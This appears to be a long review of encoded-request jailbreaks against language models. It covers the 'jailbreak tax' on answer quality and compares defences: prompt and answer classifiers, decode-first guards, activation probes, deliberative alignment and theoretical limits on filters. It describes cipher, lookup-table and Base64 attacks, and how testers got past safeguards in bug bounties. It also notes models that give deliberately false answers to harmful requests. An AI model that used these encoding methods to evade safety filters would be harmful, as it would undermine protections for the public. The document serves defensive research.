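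Progress has been uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted how readily its two new models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that, with the separate classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one test of biological misuse, unlike GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. SecureBio describes the variants as sharing the same underlying model, so the second factor apparently fell from near its maximum to zero on this test with no change in capability.

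Anthropic found something milder in Claude Mythos 5.1, which gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

These results concern jailbreaks in general or plain harmful requests. The jailbreak section of the GPT-6 Astra system card gives no separate figure for encoded requests. OpenAI used attacker models to generate a fixed set of prompts covering biological, violence and cybersecurity risks, and also ran attackers that adapt over several messages. It ran both tests without the classifiers that protect the public service, so the scores reflect the model alone.

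The fixed prompts also favour the newer model. OpenAI's attacker models designed them to defeat earlier models, and OpenAI notes that the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected. If two models are equally robust but fail on different prompts, a set of prompts chosen because they defeated the first will make the second look safer. To check that Astra had not merely learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. This is a reasonable test of whether robustness extends to new attacks, but without a breakdown by type of prompt, a high overall refusal rate could still hide a weakness to encoded requests.

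## How useful are answers obtained through an encoding?

An attacker who gets past a model's refusals still needs a correct answer, and an encoding makes mistakes more likely. If a model skips the R when decoding HOW DO I STORE PEARS, it reads PEAS and gives sound advice about the wrong food. Even a model that decodes the request correctly has to work out the answer with the codes, the table and the instructions still in its context.

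An answer obtained through an encoding can look harmful but be useless. In *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (2024), Bowen, Emmons and colleagues describe trying to reproduce a report that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. The report printed only the start of an alarming answer about making an explosive. When Bowen and colleagues obtained a full answer, its steps were to plan, gather materials, build and test, with no specific details.

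A wrong answer may be harder to spot than a vague one. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) built a checker that splits an answer into steps, looks up each step on the web, and tests whether the steps come in a workable order. On three of four public benchmarks, it rejected 22.1% to 51.0% of the sampled answers that earlier evaluations had counted as successful jailbreaks.

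Wu and colleagues also collected 154 answers from models that gave a deliberately false answer to a harmful request instead of refusing. A judge using StrongREJECT's method, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is, counted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks. The new checker still accepted 42.2%. The researchers didn't verify that every answer was false, so some of those verdicts may have been right.

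### The jailbreak tax

Few harmful questions come with an answer key. Researchers therefore put harmless questions with known answers through a jailbreak and compare the model's accuracy with its usual accuracy:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has lost 20 points, a quarter of its original score, so the tax is 25%.

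The tax also depends on whether researchers count questions that the model doesn't answer. Suppose the same model answers only half of the questions under a jailbreak and gets 80% of those right. Counting only the answered questions, the tax is zero. If researchers count every question, accuracy is 40% and the tax is 50%. The first figure reflects only the quality of the answers an attacker gets, while the second also reflects how often the attacker gets one.

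Multiple-choice questions limit how high the tax can go. With four options, a model that had lost all its useful ability could still get 25% right by guessing. If its baseline accuracy was 80%, its tax would be about 69% rather than 100%.

### The first estimates

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* described the effect in 2024, before it had this name. The first version of the paper applied jailbreaks to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Some of them lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 78% to as low as 35%, a tax of 55%, even though the researchers excluded replies that didn't choose an option.

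Bowen and colleagues report a later test of 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, in which every variation of Base64 reduced the score from 75% to below 15%, a relative drop of more than 80%. Guessing would score about 25%, so GPT-4o must often have failed to give any usable answer.

The researchers also sent harmful requests to Dolphin, an open model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests anyway, so a jailbreak could change only the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. The researchers concluded that attackers face a tradeoff between getting a model to comply and getting good answers from it.

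That trade-off may be partly an artefact of measuring willingness by keyword matching, which Nguyen and colleagues found misleading for translated requests. A jailbreak that only makes a model produce nonsense would score high on willingness and low on answer quality.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *The Jailbreak Tax* and found no such trade-off. They took models that answer maths and biology questions freely, made them refuse those subjects, and tried eight jailbreaks. They measured the tax only on questions that the model answered. It reached 92% in maths for one jailbreak and was close to zero for others. The size of the tax was not clearly related to how often a jailbreak succeeded.

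Cancelling the instruction to refuse restored full accuracy, so the losses came from the jailbreaks and not from the training or instructions that made the models refuse. Nikolić and colleagues also reworded maths problems to sound sinister, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's safety training would make it refuse them. Two jailbreaks got it to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy when jailbroken fell by up to 26%.

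None of the eight jailbreaks was a cipher. The closest to one was translation, which reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the hardest maths problems by more than 40%.

Some jailbreaks reduce a model's performance only slightly. *AgentHarm* (2024) is a benchmark of tasks that models carry out with software tools. Excluding refusals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on harmful tasks under a simple jailbreak template and 82% on similar harmless ones, while GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%. The template left the tasks in readable language, so the models did not have to decode them.

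### Stronger models lose less

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, published in May 2026 by Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, is the largest test of encodings. They applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to five Claude models and scored the answers on five biology and science benchmarks. Several of the ciphers work by substitution, as decoding tables do, but none reverses byte order.

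On average, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its baseline accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when set to think for as long as possible. The table gives the scores used to calculate these averages.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5: plain | Haiku 4.5: jailbroken | Haiku 4.5: tax | Opus 4.6: plain | Opus 4.6: jailbroken | Opus 4.6: tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
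| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 5.5% |
| WMDP Bio (hazard-related biology) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2.3% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory methods) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 24.5% |

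Most of Opus's loss comes from CloningScenarios. On the other four benchmarks, its average tax is only 3.5%.

Results on CloningScenarios also show why the tax is a poor measure of how useful jailbroken answers are to an attacker. Without extended thinking, Opus scored 75.8% on plain questions and 62.7% under the jailbreaks, a tax of 17.3%. Extended thinking raised both scores but raised the plain score more, so the tax grew even though the jailbroken answers improved. On all five benchmarks, Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored higher under the jailbreaks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, did on plain questions.

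Better decoding explains much of the difference between models. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.793 between decoding success and answer precision in GPQA Diamond transcripts from three of the models. Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. In the two-factor account, decoding affects whether an attacker gets an answer at all, and these results suggest that it also affects how good the answer is.

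Across the 28 jailbreaks, those that added more text to the prompt tended to cause greater losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The relationship was weaker but still present among the ciphers alone. A correlation can't show that decoding is the whole cause, because ciphers that are hard to read may also burden the model in other ways.

### Recall and reasoning

Averaged over all the models, the tax was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. GPQA Diamond depends more on reasoning. On unencoded questions, letting the models reason before answering raised their scores by 25 points on GPQA Diamond but by only 1 point on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall.

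Zhu and colleagues suggest that a complicated jailbreak uses up capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then build up from step to step. For example, if a jailbreak reduces accuracy from 99% to 97% per step, the tax (the relative loss of accuracy) on a one-step question is about 2%. When a question needs ten correct steps in a row, the chance of success falls from about 90% to 74%, a tax of about 18%.

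The researchers did not test this mechanism, and the pattern across benchmarks is only approximate. In the published scores, CloningScenarios has the highest average tax, 24.6%, although reasoning helped less there than on GPQA Diamond. ProtocolQA has the lowest, 11.6%, although reasoning helped more there than on WMDP Bio. For Haiku 4.5, the tax had no clear relation to the need for reasoning, presumably because the model often failed to decode the question. The researchers call the pattern suggestive because there are only five benchmarks and they also differ in other ways.

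### Do larger models always pay less?

Contrary to Zhu and colleagues' main result, Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax, the loss of accuracy caused by a jailbreak, was about as high for Llama 3.1 405B as for the 8B and 70B versions.

The kind of jailbreak may explain the disagreement. Two jailbreaks that caused some of the heaviest losses in Nikolić and colleagues' tests use another model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly. A rewrite can drop or blur something the question needs, and a better target model can't recover information that the prompt no longer contains. In some of these tests, the researchers told the rewriting model not to change the question, but losses remained. A cipher keeps every letter, so a model that decodes well enough can recover the whole question. All of Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks apply a fixed template or code, with no model rewriting the question.

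If this explanation is right, the tax should also shrink for lookup tables and byte-order reversal as models become more capable, because both encodings preserve the full text. No published test has measured the tax for byte-order reversal.

### What the 7.7% leaves out

The figure for Opus 4.6 is an average over 28 jailbreaks, nine of which aren't ciphers. Some ciphers still made every model's answers considerably less useful. All the models come from one developer. Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for other developers' models but did not test any.

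The multiple-choice format probably makes the drop in performance from encoding look smaller than it would be for a real request. The prompts contained an encoded question but plain-text answer options. A model that had decoded only half of a question about DNA could still pick the one of the four options that fitted. A request for a set of instructions wouldn't include a list of possible answers.

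The researchers also tried ten ways of prompting for each answer, such as asking the model to decode the text first or to criticise its own reasoning, and reported whichever scored best. They did the same for plain questions, so the choice doesn't automatically favour the jailbroken scores. Reporting the best score is meant to represent an attacker who tunes a jailbreak carefully. But the researchers used an answer key to find the best prompt, and an attacker with a harmful question usually doesn't have one. With a single fixed prompt, retained accuracy would have been several points lower for most jailbreaks.

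Other features of the test could make the tax look too large. Zhu and colleagues calculated accuracy over all the questions, so if a model refused a harmless question because the prompt looked suspicious, the refusal counted as a wrong answer. They also scored only one attempt at each question, but an attacker can ask again and compare the replies.

The questions were harmless, and the researchers assume that harmful ones would show similar losses. That assumption fails if a model recognises a harmful request and deliberately gives a false answer, as in the answers that Wu and colleagues collected, and a test on harmless questions can't detect this.

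Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance much more on longer tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to an agent, a model that works through many steps using tools. The model was a version of Opus 4.6 trained to help with any request. The agent scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Across nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, it lost an average of 40% of that score, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%.

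When the jailbreak was a cipher, the researchers told the agent to keep working in the cipher, which is harder than decoding a question once and then reasoning in ordinary language. They cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues, which found that models reason poorly in a cipher even when they can translate it accurately. The agent often ignored the instruction and wrote only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns in the cipher, depending on which one was used. Working in a cipher can't explain the whole loss, though, because the largest loss came from a jailbreak that isn't a cipher. The 40% figure is therefore a rough sign that performance drops more on long tasks, and an attacker who adapted a jailbreak to such tasks might lose less performance.

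### Can a developer count on bad answers?

The tax matters to developers who have to argue that a model is safe to release. They may make this argument in a safety case, a structured account of why the risk stays below some level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could pay testers to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and could grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). The developer uses the results to estimate how much the model would help someone cause harm.

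A jailbreak tax would lower those grades and so lower the estimated risk. The lower estimate is reasonable for the jailbreaks that testers tried on that model, but it is unsafe for the developer to assume that other jailbreaks, or the same ones on a newer model, will reduce answer quality as much. A developer who measured the 33.1% loss on Haiku 4.5 and applied it to Opus 4.6 would have overestimated the loss more than fourfold.

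Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that safety cases for the most capable models not rely on jailbreaks making the answers much worse. They would count on such a loss only where the developer has tested that combination of model, jailbreak and task. The weaknesses in their experiment don't undermine this advice. Even if the true loss for Opus 4.6 were two or three times the measured 7.7%, an attacker would still have most of the model's ability, and the next model would probably lose less.

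## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

If developers can't count on jailbroken answers being poor, they have to stop the model from giving them. They can filter the prompt, decode the prompt and check the result, monitor the answer, or train the model to refuse. Each option uses extra computation, blocks some harmless requests, or both.

### Filtering the prompt

The simplest filter looks for encodings on a list. This works for Base64, which has a single public definition, but nobody could list every decoding table. Even a table that only exchanges letters for letters can pair A with any of 26 letters, B with any of the remaining 25, and so on. The number of possible tables is

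26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 = 26! ≈ 4 × 10²⁶

A computer that tried a billion tables a second would need about 13 billion years to get through them.

A filter doesn't have to search for the lookup table, because the prompt contains it and the filter can read and apply it. Reversed byte order is even easier to undo, since computers use only a few standard arrangements and a program could try them all almost instantly. Finding the few harmful prompts among many harmless ones is harder than decoding them.

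A filter that blocks every prompt asking the model to decode something wouldn't need to do any decoding itself, but it would make the model much less useful for programming and data work. It would block programmers who paste in Base64 from web pages, engineers who ask why a device has stored a number in the wrong byte order, and researchers who send a column of survey answers with a decoding table such as "1 = yes, 2 = no, 9 = no reply".

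A filter that judges harm instead of format still has to cope with the rarity of harmful prompts. Suppose a share b of encoded prompts is harmful, and a classifier flags a share d of the harmful ones and a share f of the harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

P(harmful | alarm) = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

If 1 in 10,000 encoded prompts is harmful, and the classifier detects 95% of harmful prompts but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, then out of a million encoded prompts it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 9,999 harmless ones.

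| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts received | 100 | 999,900 |
| Prompts flagged | 95 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are correct, so the classifier stops about 105 harmless prompts for each harmful one. Catching all 100 harmful prompts would raise the share of correct alarms to only about 1%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

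The share of 1 in 10,000 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If 1 encoded prompt in 100 were harmful, 49% of the alarms would be correct. An operator therefore needs to know how often its own users send harmless encoded text.

A second check also helps. If the operator sent the 10,094 flagged prompts to another classifier with the same error rates but independent mistakes, about 90 harmful and 100 harmless prompts would still be flagged, so 47% of the final alarms would be correct. The operator would miss five more harmful prompts but would run the second classifier on only 1% of the traffic. If both classifiers made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing.

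Developers also have to measure a filter's false alarm rate on harmless encoded prompts, because the rate on plain prompts doesn't show how often it flags encoded ones. Zhang and colleagues found that small models often refuse harmless encoded requests, and they point out that filters have the same problem.

### Decoding the prompt and checking again

Schwarz proposes treating decoded text as untrusted until a classifier has checked it. The system would first decode the text under instructions that allow only decoding. It would then classify the result as if a user had just typed it, and only then let the model act on it. Because the classifier checks the decoded text rather than the appearance of the codes, it would let through a harmless geography question such as NAME A RIVER.

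Schwarz also wants each piece of text to carry a label recording its source and permitted uses. The system would then not treat a decoded sentence as an instruction merely because the model had produced it. It would check again before the text could influence a plan, a software tool or the model's stored memory.

The wheat-beer test gives the first step some support, since no model acted on the decoded sentence when the prompt described the task as code analysis. But the sentence was harmless, and the test didn't include a classifier. Schwarz describes a fuller design, Countermind, in a companion paper and acknowledges that it still needs an empirical test.

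In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested a decode-first filter that they built with an Australian toll-road operator, which runs a chatbot for its customers. The filter decodes Base64 and Caesar ciphers, translates other languages into English, and passes the result to LlamaGuard, an open guard model. They also fine-tuned LlamaGuard to recognise jailbreaks, changing only 0.05% of its parameters. The evaluation used more than 22,000 prompts and ten kinds of jailbreak.

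| Filter | Jailbreak prompts caught |
|---|---|
| LlamaGuard alone | 57.65% |
| With decoding | 76.23% |
| With fine-tuning | 91.67% |
| With both | 92.09% |

Decoding raises the guard's score by 18.58 points when it is the only change, but by only 0.42 points once the guard has been fine-tuned. The fine-tuned guard must therefore have caught most of the encoded prompts without decoding them. If the ten kinds of jailbreak were equally common, a guard that missed every prompt in Base64, Caesar cipher and Zulu would score at most 70%. The fine-tuned guard may have learned what such prompts look like, which would help against familiar encodings but could also make it block harmless text in the same form.

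Yang and colleagues report few false alarms, using a score that combines the detection and false alarm rates as a geometric mean. Their full system scores 96.44%, which is too high for the table's detection rate of 92.09% of jailbreaks. Even with no false alarms, that rate would give a score of √0.9209, or 95.96%. The two figures may come from different sets of prompts, but the false alarm rate is uncertain.

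The test also used the encodings that the system was built to decode. It therefore shows that decoding helps with encodings known in advance, but not how the filter would handle a table that a user had just made up.

Decoding can also lose evidence of harm. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested a similar defence for models that accept images. The system transcribes the text in an image, restates it as a plain instruction, and sends that instruction to a guard. One kind of attack succeeded 5% of the time when the guard saw only the transcription, 26% when it saw only the restatement, and 7% when it saw both. The restatement had dropped some of the evidence of harm that was in the transcription.

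That risk comes from having a model do the decoding, since models tend to replace unusual text with likely text. A short program can instead apply a lookup table or reverse a row of bytes without errors and with very little computation. A model would still have to find the table in the prompt first, because users can lay one out in many ways. None of these studies measures a filter that divides the work between a model and a program, though that seems the natural design for both transforms.

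### Monitoring the answer

A filter on the answer gives the operator another chance to stop a request that got past the first check. *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's study from January 2025, combined one classifier for prompts with another for answers. The researchers wrote a "constitution" that listed permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then generated examples of each kind, and the researchers translated, reworded and otherwise transformed them to make the classifiers' training data more varied.

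The answer classifier reads each token as the model produces it and estimates whether the whole answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer when the estimate passes a threshold, so the timing of the cut-off matters. During Anthropic's bug bounty, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one participant's jailbreak appear to work on nearly everything.

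An answer written in a private code could get past a classifier that never sees the prompt. The researchers therefore also trained the prompt classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication or to disguise an answer so nobody could understand it without the prompt. This rule doesn't ban all decoding, so a user can ask for a Base64 string to be decoded into plain English without breaking it.

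The prototype that participants attacked in the bounty was robust but impractical, because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers then trained smaller classifiers on a longer list of permitted content and tested them on attempts to get information about chemical weapons.

| Measure | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out jailbreak attempts blocked | 14% | More than 95% |
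| Refusals of ordinary traffic | Baseline | 0.38 points higher |
| Computing needed to answer | Baseline | 23.7% higher |

This is the best evidence that a defence can work on encodings it hasn't seen. The 5,681 held-out attempts used only techniques and transformations that were absent from the classifiers' training data. The researchers also removed prompts that failed to get harmful answers from a model without safety training, so blocking codes that the model couldn't read didn't raise the classifiers' score.

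The result is still weak evidence about any one encoding, because the 95% covers ciphers, translation, rewording and other kinds of jailbreak together. The researchers also chose the alarm thresholds that worked best on their collection of jailbreaks, which may have inflated the figure slightly.

In the study's other experiments, detection generally improved as the researchers added more kinds of transformation to the training data. It also improved with classifier size, and larger prompt classifiers lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. These results suggest that more varied training and a bigger classifier can give some protection against new encodings, but the bigger classifier costs more to run.

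Checking the prompt provided most of the protection. In a sample of prompts from the bounty, about 14% succeeded against the ordinary model, 2% with a prompt classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Only about 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, because participants often changed a question so much that the answer was no longer harmful.

The 0.38-point increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations sampled. It was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. When the improved classifiers covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, they wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. Covering more subjects thus led to several times as many refusals.

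### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Further testing showed that people could get past the original pair of classifiers by disguising answers so that they made sense only alongside the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published a year later, therefore replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first, then checks each part of the answer together with the prompt. If a user defines a private table and the model replies in that code, the classifier's input includes both the coded reply and the table.

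This increased the computation needed for the safeguards by about 50%, so the researchers added a first stage that needs less. In the final system, a linear probe reads the activations that the model has already computed while writing its answer. It sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. The researchers estimate that a probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

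During training, the researchers average the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't count as harm:

average score at token t = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

where zₜ is the score at token t. If the probe sends an exchange to the second stage, the system combines the two verdicts:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with the classifier works well because they tend to make different mistakes. Pairing two separate classifiers gave a smaller gain because their outputs were more similar.

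Paid testers attacked four versions of the system, using any technique they liked. An attack counted as a serious flaw if it got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
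| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The computing figure is relative to the first system, a new version of the 2025 design. If that version added about as much computing as the original did, the final safeguards would add less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model. The probe sent about 5.5% of ordinary exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system refused 0.05%.

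Costs certainly fell, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found only 14 flaws in the first and last systems combined. If the two systems had been equally easy to break, testers would still have found at most one flaw in the last one about 15% of the time, given the smaller number of attempts on it. The questions, payments and guarded models also changed between rounds.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. For the third system in the table, the paid testers found no jailbreak that answered all eight in as much detail as an unguarded model, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Whether testing finds a jailbreak therefore depends partly on who does the testing.

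Even a defence that fails can make an attack less useful, because the complicated prompts it forces on the attacker can lower the model's accuracy. Against the older classifiers, the researchers tried two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. These attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%, a relative loss (or "jailbreak tax") of 34% and 56%. This benefit may shrink, since newer models lose less accuracy under complicated prompts.

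### Training the model to check what it has decoded

External classifiers don't change the model, so it may still answer a request they miss. Training can change the model itself, and reasoning models are promising candidates for it because they often write out the decoded request before they reply.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that takes advantage of this. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, gives it OpenAI's written safety rules along with various requests, and collects answers whose reasoning refers to the rules. It then trains the model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompts, so that the model learns to recall the rules unaided. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a second model, which is given the rules, scores the answers, and the training favours those that score well.

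OpenAI illustrates the result with an example in which a user writes to o1 in rot-13, asking for help with hiding payments from the police. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request into English, compares it with OpenAI's policy and decides to refuse because of what the request asks for.

One example doesn't show how often this happens, and rot-13 is among the codes that models know best. The research behind the method also tested whether safety reasoning learned on plain text carries over to encoded text. OpenAI claims that the method generalises strongly to unfamiliar situations, but its summary gives no separate result for encodings. If the claim holds for codes, the method reduces mismatched generalisation by teaching the model a rule about content that applies to any text it can read.

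Reasoning may have less influence on the decision than the example suggests. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a model's activations at the start of its reasoning already largely determine whether it will refuse, and that later reasoning often changes little. This would be a serious weakness for encoded requests, because the model hasn't yet written out the decoded text at that point. The same paper cites a 2025 study in which many poorly aligned reasoning models recognised harmful requests and leaned towards refusing for most of their reasoning, but lost that inclination just before they answered. Developers may therefore need to train a model to decide after decoding, and then to keep to its decision.

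A more direct approach is to add encoded requests to the safety training, but the model may learn only the encodings it was shown. In early experiments for *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers fine-tuned models on successful attacks, but the improvement didn't reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to computer code. This was one reason they built separate classifiers, which they can also retrain without changing the main model.

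General safety training doesn't seem to close the gap between plain and encoded text either. Zhang and colleagues found that it improved Tülu's handling of both by about the same amount.

The training data should also include harmless encoded requests. If every encoded example is harmful, a model can get all of them right by refusing every encoded request. Claude v1.3 seems to have learned this kind of shortcut for role play. If the data instead pairs harmful requests with matched harmless ones in the same code, the model has to read the content to tell them apart. The results for Anthropic's classifiers suggest that using many different transformations would help too, but they may not carry over to a model that has to answer requests as well as judge them.

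In *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways*, Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) propose requiring the model to decode any cipher in a prompt before answering. They would give it tools to detect and decode ciphers, and a scratchpad hidden from the user. The model would refuse if the decoded text was harmful, or if it couldn't turn the codes into plain English. They add that the check should run at every step of a long conversation.

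The second rule deals with encodings that nobody has anticipated. A model that can't read a text would treat it as unsafe, whereas most filters let through whatever they fail to recognise. This would inconvenience people who send data that was never meant to form words, such as encrypted files, identification codes or DNA sequences. Goldstein and colleagues don't report how many attacks the scratchpad would stop or how many harmless prompts it would refuse.

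They also suggest looking inside models for patterns that many encodings share, which could trigger caution. Their evidence is a preliminary experiment with one encoding on one model, Llama 3.1 405B. An encoding that disturbs a model's activations does so whether or not the request is harmful, so the defence would still need a way to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Can a filter be weaker than the model it guards?

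Operators want filters to use much less compute than the models they protect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that this difference in compute limits what filters can guarantee.

Their main theorem concerns filters that check a prompt before the model receives it. The filter's designers may study how the model behaves, but the filter cannot access the model's internal workings while in use. It runs significantly faster than the model, and it has to let through innocent prompts, which must be varied. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that anyone can seal quickly but that take a set amount of computation to open, whatever method is used. Nobody has proved that they exist, but cryptographers have proposed several designs.

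Under these assumptions, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from innocent ones. In symbols,

P(filter blocks | harmful prompt) ≈ P(filter blocks | innocent prompt)

A filter that blocked 1% of innocent prompts would therefore catch only about 1% of the harmful ones, which is no better than blocking prompts at random.

No general method can therefore produce a fast, external prompt filter that is guaranteed to work for every possible model. The theorem does not show that filters fail on the models people use, because the proof needs only one model that behaves in the required way. Ball and colleagues concede that theirs may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves took more than $60 million. The example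 is a good reason to take such results seriously, but it isn't evidence that current models have this weakness.

Decoding tables and byte-order reversal don't meet the theorem's conditions, because its proof depends on a message that the filter doesn't have enough time to read. Looking up 80 codes in a table takes 80 steps, and reversing 80 bytes takes about as many, whether a large model or a small program does it. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard probably missed encoded requests because they couldn't read most of the encodings, which a developer can fix with a more capable guard or a decoding program.

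Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters that applies when harm itself is hard to judge, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering the company away from certain kinds of customer. They accept that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Decoded instructions for a weapon are usually much closer to the easy case.

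Goldstein and colleagues cite a different limit, Rice's theorem. It implies that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, such as being safe. If prompts can make a model carry out any computation, no filter can classify every prompt correctly. A filter can still block the prompts it can't classify, but the theorem doesn't determine how many of those prompts would come from real users, so these false alarms have to be measured like any others.

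Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't make a model safe without access to its internal workings. The probe in Anthropic's 2026 system reads the activations of the model it guards, so the theorem on prompt filters doesn't apply to it. The probe could still fail, because it can detect only what the activations represent, and experiments on small models haven't yet established how clearly they represent harm in encoded text.
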